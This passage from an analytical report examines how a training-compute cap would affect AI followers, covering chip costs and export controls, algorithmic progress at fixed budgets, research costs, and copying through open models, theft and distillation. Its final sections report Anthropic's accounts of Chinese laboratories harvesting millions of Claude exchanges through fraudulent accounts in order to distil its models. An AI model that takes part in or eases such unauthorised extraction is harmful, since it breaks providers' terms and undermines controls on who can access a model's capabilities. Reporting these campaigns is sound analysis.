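The true difference is smaller than this, because in a shortage an owner that trains on its own chips gives up the $3 an hour it could have earned by renting them out. But owning the chips lets a leader plan without worrying about next year's rent, and if rents rise, its chips become more valuable while a follower that rents has to pay more.

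Matsuoka compares the costs of running models, not training them. He estimates that a newcomer buying the latest chips in 2026 pays 3.2 times as much as an established company with paid-off chips to move the same amount of data through memory, a step that limits how fast a model writes text. The ratio falls to 1.9 in 2027, when a new generation of chips arrives, then rises to about 3, or above 4 if the shortage continues. Newcomers do not catch up in his model because the companies that could afford each generation of chips when it was new still have them once they are paid off. His figures suggest that a newcomer planning to buy chips should do so in 2027.

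Some leaders also design their own chips. In Epoch AI's data, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 gave 4.4 times as much. Those figures are favorable to Google and Amazon because they are based on what the companies pay their manufacturers, not what a customer would pay to rent the chips. A follower buying Nvidia's best chip would have got 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. Earlier that year, Chinese buyers of the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules, got only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Two developers with the same budget may therefore be able to afford training runs of very different sizes.

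### Who may buy or rent the chips

The H20 is poor value because of policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, so even a Chinese company with plenty of money may be unable to buy the best hardware. Many such companies rented chips in Southeast Asia instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a rule from October 2023 banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention selling that entity time on a chip that stayed abroad.

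On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to restrict the rental of advanced chips in foreign data centres. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know it gives a company with a Chinese parent access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit also covers companies from other countries under US arms restrictions. It applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres that share work, and to chips already installed if their use changes. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover the service of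 providing computing capacity.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The newsletter ChinaTalk converts this to about 760 H100s. At 25 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size could finish a 10^24 run in about two months, a 10^25 run in 20 months and a 10^26 run in 17 years. Under a cap at 10^24, the rule would not stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips abroad for a run at the ceiling. Under a cap at 10^26, a company that could not get a licence would be unable to reach the ceiling by renting.

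The rule could have a large effect on China's total supply. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of Chinese companies' compute and a third of what they can use for the most advanced training, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. In its model, for every ten percentage points of this rented compute that the rule removes, the growth of China's frontier compute is delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If that relationship held throughout, removing all of it would cause a delay of about a year.

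BIS is unlikely to remove all of it. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States and exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, an exemption that a lenient regulator could interpret broadly. Smuggling also continues. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having reached China illegally through Malaysia. ChinaTalk also doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote.

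The controls also affect followers outside China. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts buyers based in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments. An American company building in Brazil may therefore not need the licence that a Brazilian company needs. By contrast, BIS is letting the United Arab Emirates' government and certain companies receive advanced chips without a licence, under an agreement that also commits the UAE to invest in American infrastructure.

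A state that has permission to train still needs somewhere to run the chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to running its first chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The European Union has less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute, and more than a year after it announced a programme of very large AI data centres, construction had not begun on any of them. These delays would matter little under a low cap, since 520 chips fit in a corner of an existing building. Under a cap at 10^26, a state that wanted to train on its own soil might have the money years before it had a data centre ready for the chips.

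### The research behind the run

A newcomer that can afford one run at the ceiling may not be able to afford the research needed to make it a good run. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took only about a tenth to a quarter of research compute spending. If those proportions held for a newcomer, its total research compute would cost four to ten times as much as its final runs. With a single final run at 10^24 FLOP, the total would be $15 million to $35 million, and with one at 10^26, $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion.

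A follower that learns from the leaders' experiments might manage with less, and Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their data. MiniMax's share, the highest of the three, fits the idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute Denain and Wu could only estimate roughly. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, though this is a lower bound because the calculation still includes the research that went into them. We therefore cannot tell from these data how much experimentation a follower avoids.

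A cap would also shrink the share of a leader's budget that goes to each final run. At a ceiling of 10^24, a leader with a $5 billion research compute budget would spend less than a tenth of one per cent of it on each final run. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which at current rents would buy about 1,200 runs at the ceiling. A newcomer with $10 million could afford three. The leader could try hundreds of recipes at full size and release the best model, while the newcomer would have to find a good recipe within three runs.

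Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between them. Spending on experiments therefore overstates how much computation they receive, but nobody has published figures showing by how much.

### xAI, a late entrant with plenty of money

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, eight years after he helped found OpenAI. The company, now part of SpaceX, shows how quickly a well-funded firm can close a gap in compute when it can legally buy the chips. Its first large data centre, Colossus, started up in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s and has since grown to more than 200,000 AI chips and around 300 megawatts. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which had the largest training run on record. xAI had taken the lead in training compute in a little over two years. A follower with a fixed budget would need far longer to close even a tenfold gap by waiting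 for cheaper chips.

Performance was harder to achieve. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judges that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, meaning that other developers could match their performance with less compute. According to Matsuoka, by mid-2026 xAI was renting out its entire first data centre to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. Matsuoka groups xAI with Meta as "former AI labs" that now sell computing power. That label may be premature, since Musk said in the autumn that SpaceX had borrowed $40 billion for more chips and data centres.

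A cap would have prevented xAI from catching up the way it did. At 25 per cent utilisation, 200,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours, after which the law would forbid training the model any further. A newcomer could still spend billions on experiments, staff and capacity to serve customers, but it could no longer make up for weaker methods by training a bigger model than anyone else.

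## Algorithmic progress at a fixed training budget

Once a developer trains at the ceiling, its new models can improve only through better algorithms and data. How far followers would trail, and how long old models would outperform new ones, depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows with compute fixed. Researchers have mostly measured efficiency in years when compute was growing quickly, and their estimates of the gain range from under 2x to about 60x per year.

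### Why the published rates disagree

The best-known rate, roughly threefold a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law in which loss depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, and the other two terms shrink as the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) grow. The analysis also assumes that each parameter and token counts for more in later years, so a newer model behaves like an older one with a larger N and D. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the result, which is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year.

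The method assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Anson Ho, the lead author, now calls that assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Developers with more compute may also have better methods, and a regression can fail to separate the two effects. Ho cites a critique by Parker Whitfill that suggests the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the confidence interval for the yearly gain widened to between 1.5 and 64.

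Ho and colleagues got a higher figure, about sixfold a year, from the combined capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They treated a model's capability as k × log(training compute) + b, where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in size but not in method, and had only 12, all from Meta's Llama families. The yearly rate ranged from twofold to 50-fold depending on the family. The sixfold estimate covers newer models than the 2024 paper and includes some gains from post-training.

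The highest figures come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). Scher measured catch-up progress, which is the rate of decline in the compute needed to match an existing model. For each of a dozen scores on a benchmark index, he tracked how the least compute needed to reach it changed among models from 2023 to 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward scores with better data was close to 60-fold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute.

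The individual trends are very noisy, ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and each rests on at most eight record-setting models. A commenter on Scher's post objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models use more inference compute to get their scores. The commenter also suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had made later progress look faster than it was. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. His best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

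A follower can catch up to last year's frontier faster than the frontier itself advances, because the follower knows that the goal is achievable and can train on a stronger model's outputs. Mertens and colleagues found the same difference in speed. Improvements shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient over their sample period, or about 2.3-fold a year, but the compute needed to reach some modest scores fell by as much as 8,000-fold, or about 40-fold a year.

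### How much past progress depended on growing compute

All these rates are hard to apply to a cap if better algorithms help large runs more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training old and new kinds of language model. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

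A compute-equivalent gain measures how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. If the new method with C/f(C) FLOP matches the old one with C FLOP, the gain is f(C). For some methods the gain is the same at every scale, and for others it grows with compute.

The first experiments were ablations, which change one component of a model and measure the effect. They compared how much compute a transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach the same loss with older and newer components. Moving a step that rescales the numbers inside the model reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, and simplifying that step reduced it by a factor of 1.09. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of encoding word order by 1.44. Changes to the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment made less than 5 per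 cent difference.

Multiplying the separate gains from four post-2017 changes predicted a 3.55-fold improvement, but the four together gave only a 1.33-fold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car, where the poor fit would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

The experiments also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard kind of network for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running memory, while a transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. At this small scale, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Published estimates for innovations not tested in the experiments give a further factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied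 together, these gains come to about 76, far short of 22,000.

The scaling runs offered an explanation for the difference. The team trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, then fitted curves to the results:

| Model | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^−0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 74.9 × C^−0.089 |
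| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^−0.093 |

The two transformer curves are nearly parallel on a logarithmic plot, so the post-2017 components gave about the same gain at every scale tested. The LSTM's curve is flatter, so on these fits the transformer's advantage grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. The advantage was 7.9-fold at the weakest performance compared and 29-fold at a stronger one.

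Dividing a training budget better between model size and data also helps more as compute grows. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues used the published scaling laws, without new training runs, to calculate that the benefit of switching is small at modest budgets and larger at large ones.

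When the estimates are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the transformer accounts for a 352-fold efficiency gain, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7-fold, and the other changes counted for 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the two scale-dependent changes, account for more than 10 of those doublings, or 88 per cent. The total is still short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5. Better data and many small improvements might explain the gap, or the LSTM curve might be slightly wrong.

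### What a ceiling does to these gains

These results suggest that past algorithmic progress mostly helped developers with a lot of compute. Efficiency at the frontier rose by a factor of thousands or tens of thousands, but for training runs of 10^16 FLOP it may have risen only about 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that a decade of Moore's law would have given. A university group with a few chips could read the transformer paper as soon as it was published, but would have benefited from it much less than Google.

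Some methods gain a larger advantage over older ones as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues show that when developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, measured efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer, so measuring against an old baseline can be misleading. A cap would stop training runs from growing, which would hold the transformer's advantage over the LSTM constant. Efficiency would then rise only when someone found a better method or better data.

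Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper to estimate that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Those gains work out to about 3.5-fold and 1.9-fold a year. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so without another invention on that scale the rate would have been far lower.

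Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured progress at fixed budgets directly. They took one openly published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Switching from the oldest recipe and dataset to the newest raised efficiency about 1.57-fold a year. Any late entrant could have had those gains for free. But Patel and Han used fairly easy tests and left out synthetic data and post-training. They also note that large models may gain less from careful data filtering.

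Recent experience suggests that progress under a cap would be faster than such low rates imply. Ho notes in Epoch AI's essay that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did substantially better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From that test, Ho calculates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year across OpenAI's non-reasoning models. Training models to reason before answering was worth roughly another tenfold increase in pre-training compute on some science and mathematics tests, though it required more inference. Ho's best guess for all progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 50-fold.

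The Gundlach experiments were also small. The final runs took three days on eight older Nvidia chips, and the largest model had under 30 million parameters. The team's estimates for 2023 extend the curves about five powers of ten beyond the LSTM runs, and reaching a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would extend them nearly two more. When the team changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17 to more than 2 million. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have transformers.

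The direction of the result is more certain than its size, and nobody has yet properly measured how the benefit of algorithmic advances varies with scale. Forethought cites later studies suggesting that mixture-of-experts designs help large runs more, whereas Gundlach and colleagues treated them as equally useful at every scale. Reinforcement learning probably also helps large runs more, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can strengthen whatever worked.

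If leaders' secret methods also depend on scale, a low compute cap would make them less valuable. Suppose a leader has a method that multiplies effective compute by 10 in a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and its advantage grows with compute at the same rate as the transformer's did over the LSTM. At 10^24 FLOP, the method would multiply effective compute by less than 2. Some secrets, such as good data filtering, would be as valuable or more valuable in smaller runs.

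Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth did. A follower that planned on frontier AI standing still under a cap could therefore find it still improving in the early years.

### How much compute it takes to find a better method

A cap could slow progress more if new methods required huge experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their methods in detail. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the compute behind every model trained for it, then added up the results. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

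Some of the most important ideas needed very little computation. All the models in the original transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. At the August 2026 price of an H100 and 25 per cent utilisation, this would cost about $140. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without a full training run. They could still require a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, used machines with the combined speed of about fifty H100s.

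However, the requirements are growing. Excluding innovations that used almost no FLOP, each year the compute used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold and the speed of the hardware roughly doubled. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will require 10^24 FLOP in total and around 1,000 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed if their experiments had been limited. They could have developed about half using no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. They could also have developed about half using no more than eight H100s, which would rent for about $210,000 a year at $3 an hour each. He concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and he expects for the same reason that American export controls will do little to slow it in rival states.

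These hypothetical limits are much stricter than the caps in the two main drafts because they apply to all the experiments behind an innovation together, rather than to each run. Even the median innovation of 2028 could be developed legally under those drafts if its 10^24 FLOP were spread over many small trials, though MIRI's inspectors would have to approve any trial above 10^22 FLOP.

The catalogue understates how much compute research takes. Barnett counted the experiments in papers that succeeded, but left out failed projects, most follow-up tests at larger scale and the earlier work each paper built on. He could not include post-training methods or the methods of closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He also counted every innovation equally, so the half that remained possible might have contributed much more or much less than half of the progress.

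Failed projects matter most to developers with small budgets. At the same rent and utilisation, OpenAI's yearly research compute budget would pay for nearly 1,500 projects of 10^24 FLOP, MiniMax's for about 40, and a newcomer's $10 million for two or three. If one project in twenty succeeded (an illustrative rate), OpenAI would find more than 70 useful methods in a year and MiniMax about two. The newcomer would most likely find none, even though a major discovery can come from a project it could afford.

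The transformer could have been developed on a small budget and still have brought benefits that grew with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A reply on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objects that researchers first developed the three largest at tiny scale. Both can be partly right, because an idea may work in a small test without showing how valuable it will become. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a cap could prevent researchers from recognising methods that help only in very large runs. But a method that helps only above the cap would be no use to anyone who obeyed the cap. At a ceiling of 10^24, a serious follower could test its most promising ideas at full size, which it cannot do at today's frontier.

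### Scarcity, large budgets and secrecy

Developers with few chips have a stronger incentive to use them well. Barnett expects that under a cap, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models. DeepSeek, which had much less compute than its American rivals, got strong results by reducing the memory its models needed, using a mixture-of-experts design and doing much of the arithmetic at lower precision. A developer with limited hardware can therefore contribute to the frontier, although the most effective of these methods work best at scale. The next section covers how much such laboratories also owe to copying.

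Scarce compute can encourage good choices, but it also limits how many ideas a laboratory can try. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many methods that look good in small tests fail in large ones. A laboratory with spare chips can find out which ones fail, and can give a new method enough compute for its advantage over a carefully tuned older one to show.

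Economists' models of research give a rough idea of how much this extra effort could improve efficiency. In the version Ho describes, doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, and estimates of r range from below 1 to above it. If a leader had done ten times as much research as a follower and nothing had leaked, its methods would be about three times as efficient if r were 0.5, and ten times as efficient if r were 1. The difference should be smaller in practice, because followers can use the published literature. The calculation also treats research effort as a single quantity, although laboratories may be short of chips, good researchers or both.

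A large research budget produces a lasting advantage only if the leader can keep its findings to itself. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a meaningful part of efficiency gains is proprietary and that methods may spread more slowly than is often assumed. The experiments by Gundlach and by Patel and Han used published methods, so they cannot show how far ahead private methods are. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that progress was "maybe ~4x/year". If he was including his company's unpublished work, his guess suggests that private progress was only slightly faster than the threefold historical rate.

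Keeping methods secret gives a leader a larger advantage when the field is moving faster. If the methods stay hidden for six months, the leader's efficiency advantage is the square root of the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year. The next table compares this advantage with how long it would take before a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match a grandfathered one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming that both start from the same methods.

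| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Wait to match the old model | Value of a six-month secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, public methods and data | 13.8 years | 1.3-fold |
| 1.9 | Forethought, compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 9.7 years | 1.4-fold |
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 5.7 years | 1.7-fold |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, combined benchmarks | 3.5 years | 2.4-fold |
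| 16 | Scher, median catch-up rate | 2.2 years | 4-fold |
| 60 | Scher, weighted catch-up rate | 1.5 years | 7.7-fold |

Slow algorithmic progress would make it easier for followers to match a leader's new models but harder to match its old, grandfathered ones. If algorithms improved 1.57-fold a year, keeping methods secret for six months would hardly matter, but a newcomer would spend more than a decade behind the grandfathered models. If they improved sixfold a year, new models would overtake the old ones within four years, but in the meantime a leader that kept its methods secret would have a substantial advantage.

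The two catch-up rates are the least likely to describe a whole industry training at the cap. A follower can improve that fast while it has stronger models to learn from, but leaders at the cap would have to find the next improvement themselves. Fast progress might also lead governments to lower the cap. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that they would have to do so once developers could train catastrophically dangerous models below it. The waits in the table assume a fixed cap. If governments lowered it as fast as efficiency rose, new models would never catch up with the grandfathered ones.

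A cap would also give leaders more reason to keep their methods secret. A laboratory that publishes a good method today can still stay ahead by training a larger model than its rivals can afford. Once it was training at the cap, publishing the method would give away one of the few advantages its new models had left.

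## Copying from the leaders and how far it has carried followers

Even if a leader publishes nothing, its rivals can query its models as customers and learn a good deal without repeating its research. This narrows the gap only if followers gain more from it than leaders do. In an April 2026 essay about laboratories with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, Epoch AI points out that a trick that helps both sides equally leaves the tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

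### Published papers and open models

Published papers help leaders as well as followers. For example, American laboratories were free to adopt DeepSeek's memory-saving design and its less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese innovations spill over to American companies in this way, and that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. Researchers who change jobs also carry knowledge in both directions. If leaders stopped publishing under a cap and followers did not, papers would help the leaders more.

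Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, help followers more than leaders, who gain little from a model weaker than their own. A late entrant that downloads the best open model starts within months of the frontier and pays nothing for pre-training, but downloading it does not teach the entrant how to build the next one.

The supply of open models depends on a few companies, many of them followers themselves. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also covers AI risk, most Chinese developers release their best models openly, though Epoch AI notes that Alibaba keeps its strongest models closed. Companies also change their policies. Epoch AI notes that Baidu switched to open releases after DeepSeek's success, while Meta, once the most vocal advocate of open models, has been moving away from them.

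### Rebuilding a result that others have shown to be possible

Once one laboratory has shown that something works, others know it is worth the effort. Such a demonstration sometimes determines what a company works on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a person familiar with DeepSeek who said the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not launched in 2022.

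Epoch AI describes two cases of followers rebuilding a leader's system. In the first, a small academic team took seven months or less to build RoseTTAFold, a rival to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or training methods. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 about 90. RoseTTAFold used perhaps half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

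The other case is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Several laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. Epoch AI has also heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it, which would make another leader the fastest to copy it. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement, so everyone took longer to catch up than the public dates suggest.

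R1 used less compute than o1, but still four times as much as the two main drafts would allow. A follower under those drafts would have to reproduce such a result with a smaller model.

By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms in similar fields spend 10 per cent more on research. Epoch AI doubts that a benefit of this size could make up for having a tenth of the compute. But market value is a poor proxy for the efficiency of a training run, so the estimate is weak evidence either way.

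### Buying late and stealing

Followers have little pre-training data to copy from the leaders because they already have most of it. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, explains that Chinese and American laboratories largely train on the same, mostly Western, internet. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and the big Chinese platforms keep outsiders from collecting their content.

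For post-training, by contrast, developers buy specialised datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of checking whether the model has succeeded. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026. ChinaTalk reports that leaders pay a premium for the newest material, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply some months later. Its example of a laboratory that waits and pays a tenth of the price is hypothetical.

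Waiting for prices to fall is the legal way of copying that most clearly favours followers, since a leader that waited would lose its lead. It might matter even more under a low cap, because when a training run costs $3.4 million, good data could easily cost more.

Theft can help a follower much more. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists industrial espionage alongside distillation and the pursuit of chips as ways China's government and developers have tried to get around their compute shortage. A follower that stole a leader's parameters would have the leader's model the same day, and a limit on training compute would not stop it from running the copy. How much theft has contributed so far is unknown, because successful thieves keep quiet and victims may not know what they have lost.

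### What distillation can transfer

In distillation, a student model trains on the answers of a stronger teacher model. In the strict sense of the term, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which outsiders seldom see. Most people now also use "distillation" for training on the teacher's text.

Training a student model on a teacher's outputs takes little compute because the teacher's developer has already run the search for good solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail many times before it finds one, but a student can learn from the solution without repeating the failures. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model whose score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

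Epoch AI's essay compares DeepSeek-R1 with four student models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
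| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The smallest student keeps 86 per cent of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME, so MATH results alone exaggerate how much compute distillation can replace. Epoch AI finds that distillation saves several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA.

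Training the 32-billion-parameter student on the examples cost an estimated $2,600, excluding the pre-training of the Qwen model and the teacher's answers. The examples came to about 4 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, so the run needed roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP. The cost estimate assumes the same rent and utilisation as the $3.4 million figure.

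Evidence on broader abilities is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used techniques other than distillation, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones, and they probably have several times fewer parameters. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

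Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of skills. A follower that wants a model to reason well in many settings probably also has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

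In April 2026, a White House memorandum claimed that models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true and cites the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can in principle surpass the original in one field, since its developer can add other data and further training, but that would not make it better across the board.

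### How much copying has taken place

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China. The company has a commercial interest in the subject and campaigns for tighter export controls, and no outsider has published a check of its counts. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of harvesting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), published in September, described much larger campaigns. The September figures below are taken from Infobae's account of that report, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

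| Disclosed | Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million, May to July |
| September | Moonshot AI | over 23 million, May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| September | Z.ai | over 3.4 million, June to July |

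Followers also copied quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

These counts measure how much the laboratories took, but it is much harder to say what they gained. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax's exchanges might amount to about 100 billion tokens if each ran to 10,000 tokens. That would be 25 times the data in the R1 experiment. Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who suggested the 10,000 figure, thinks this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. But some of the traffic may never have become training data. According to Infobae, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, and Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a student model's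 abilities also depend partly on how much compute its developer has to train it.

The value of copying a particular model also changes over time. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert argues that Claude was especially worth copying in early 2026 because no other model was as good at agentic work, meaning long tasks in which a model uses tools on its own. He expected that advantage to fade within months.

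China's government denies the accusations, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. That is true of distillation in general, but Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects to treating the whole country as distillers when Anthropic's February report accused three laboratories out of many. The September report accused at least seven.

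### Whether hiding the reasoning stops it

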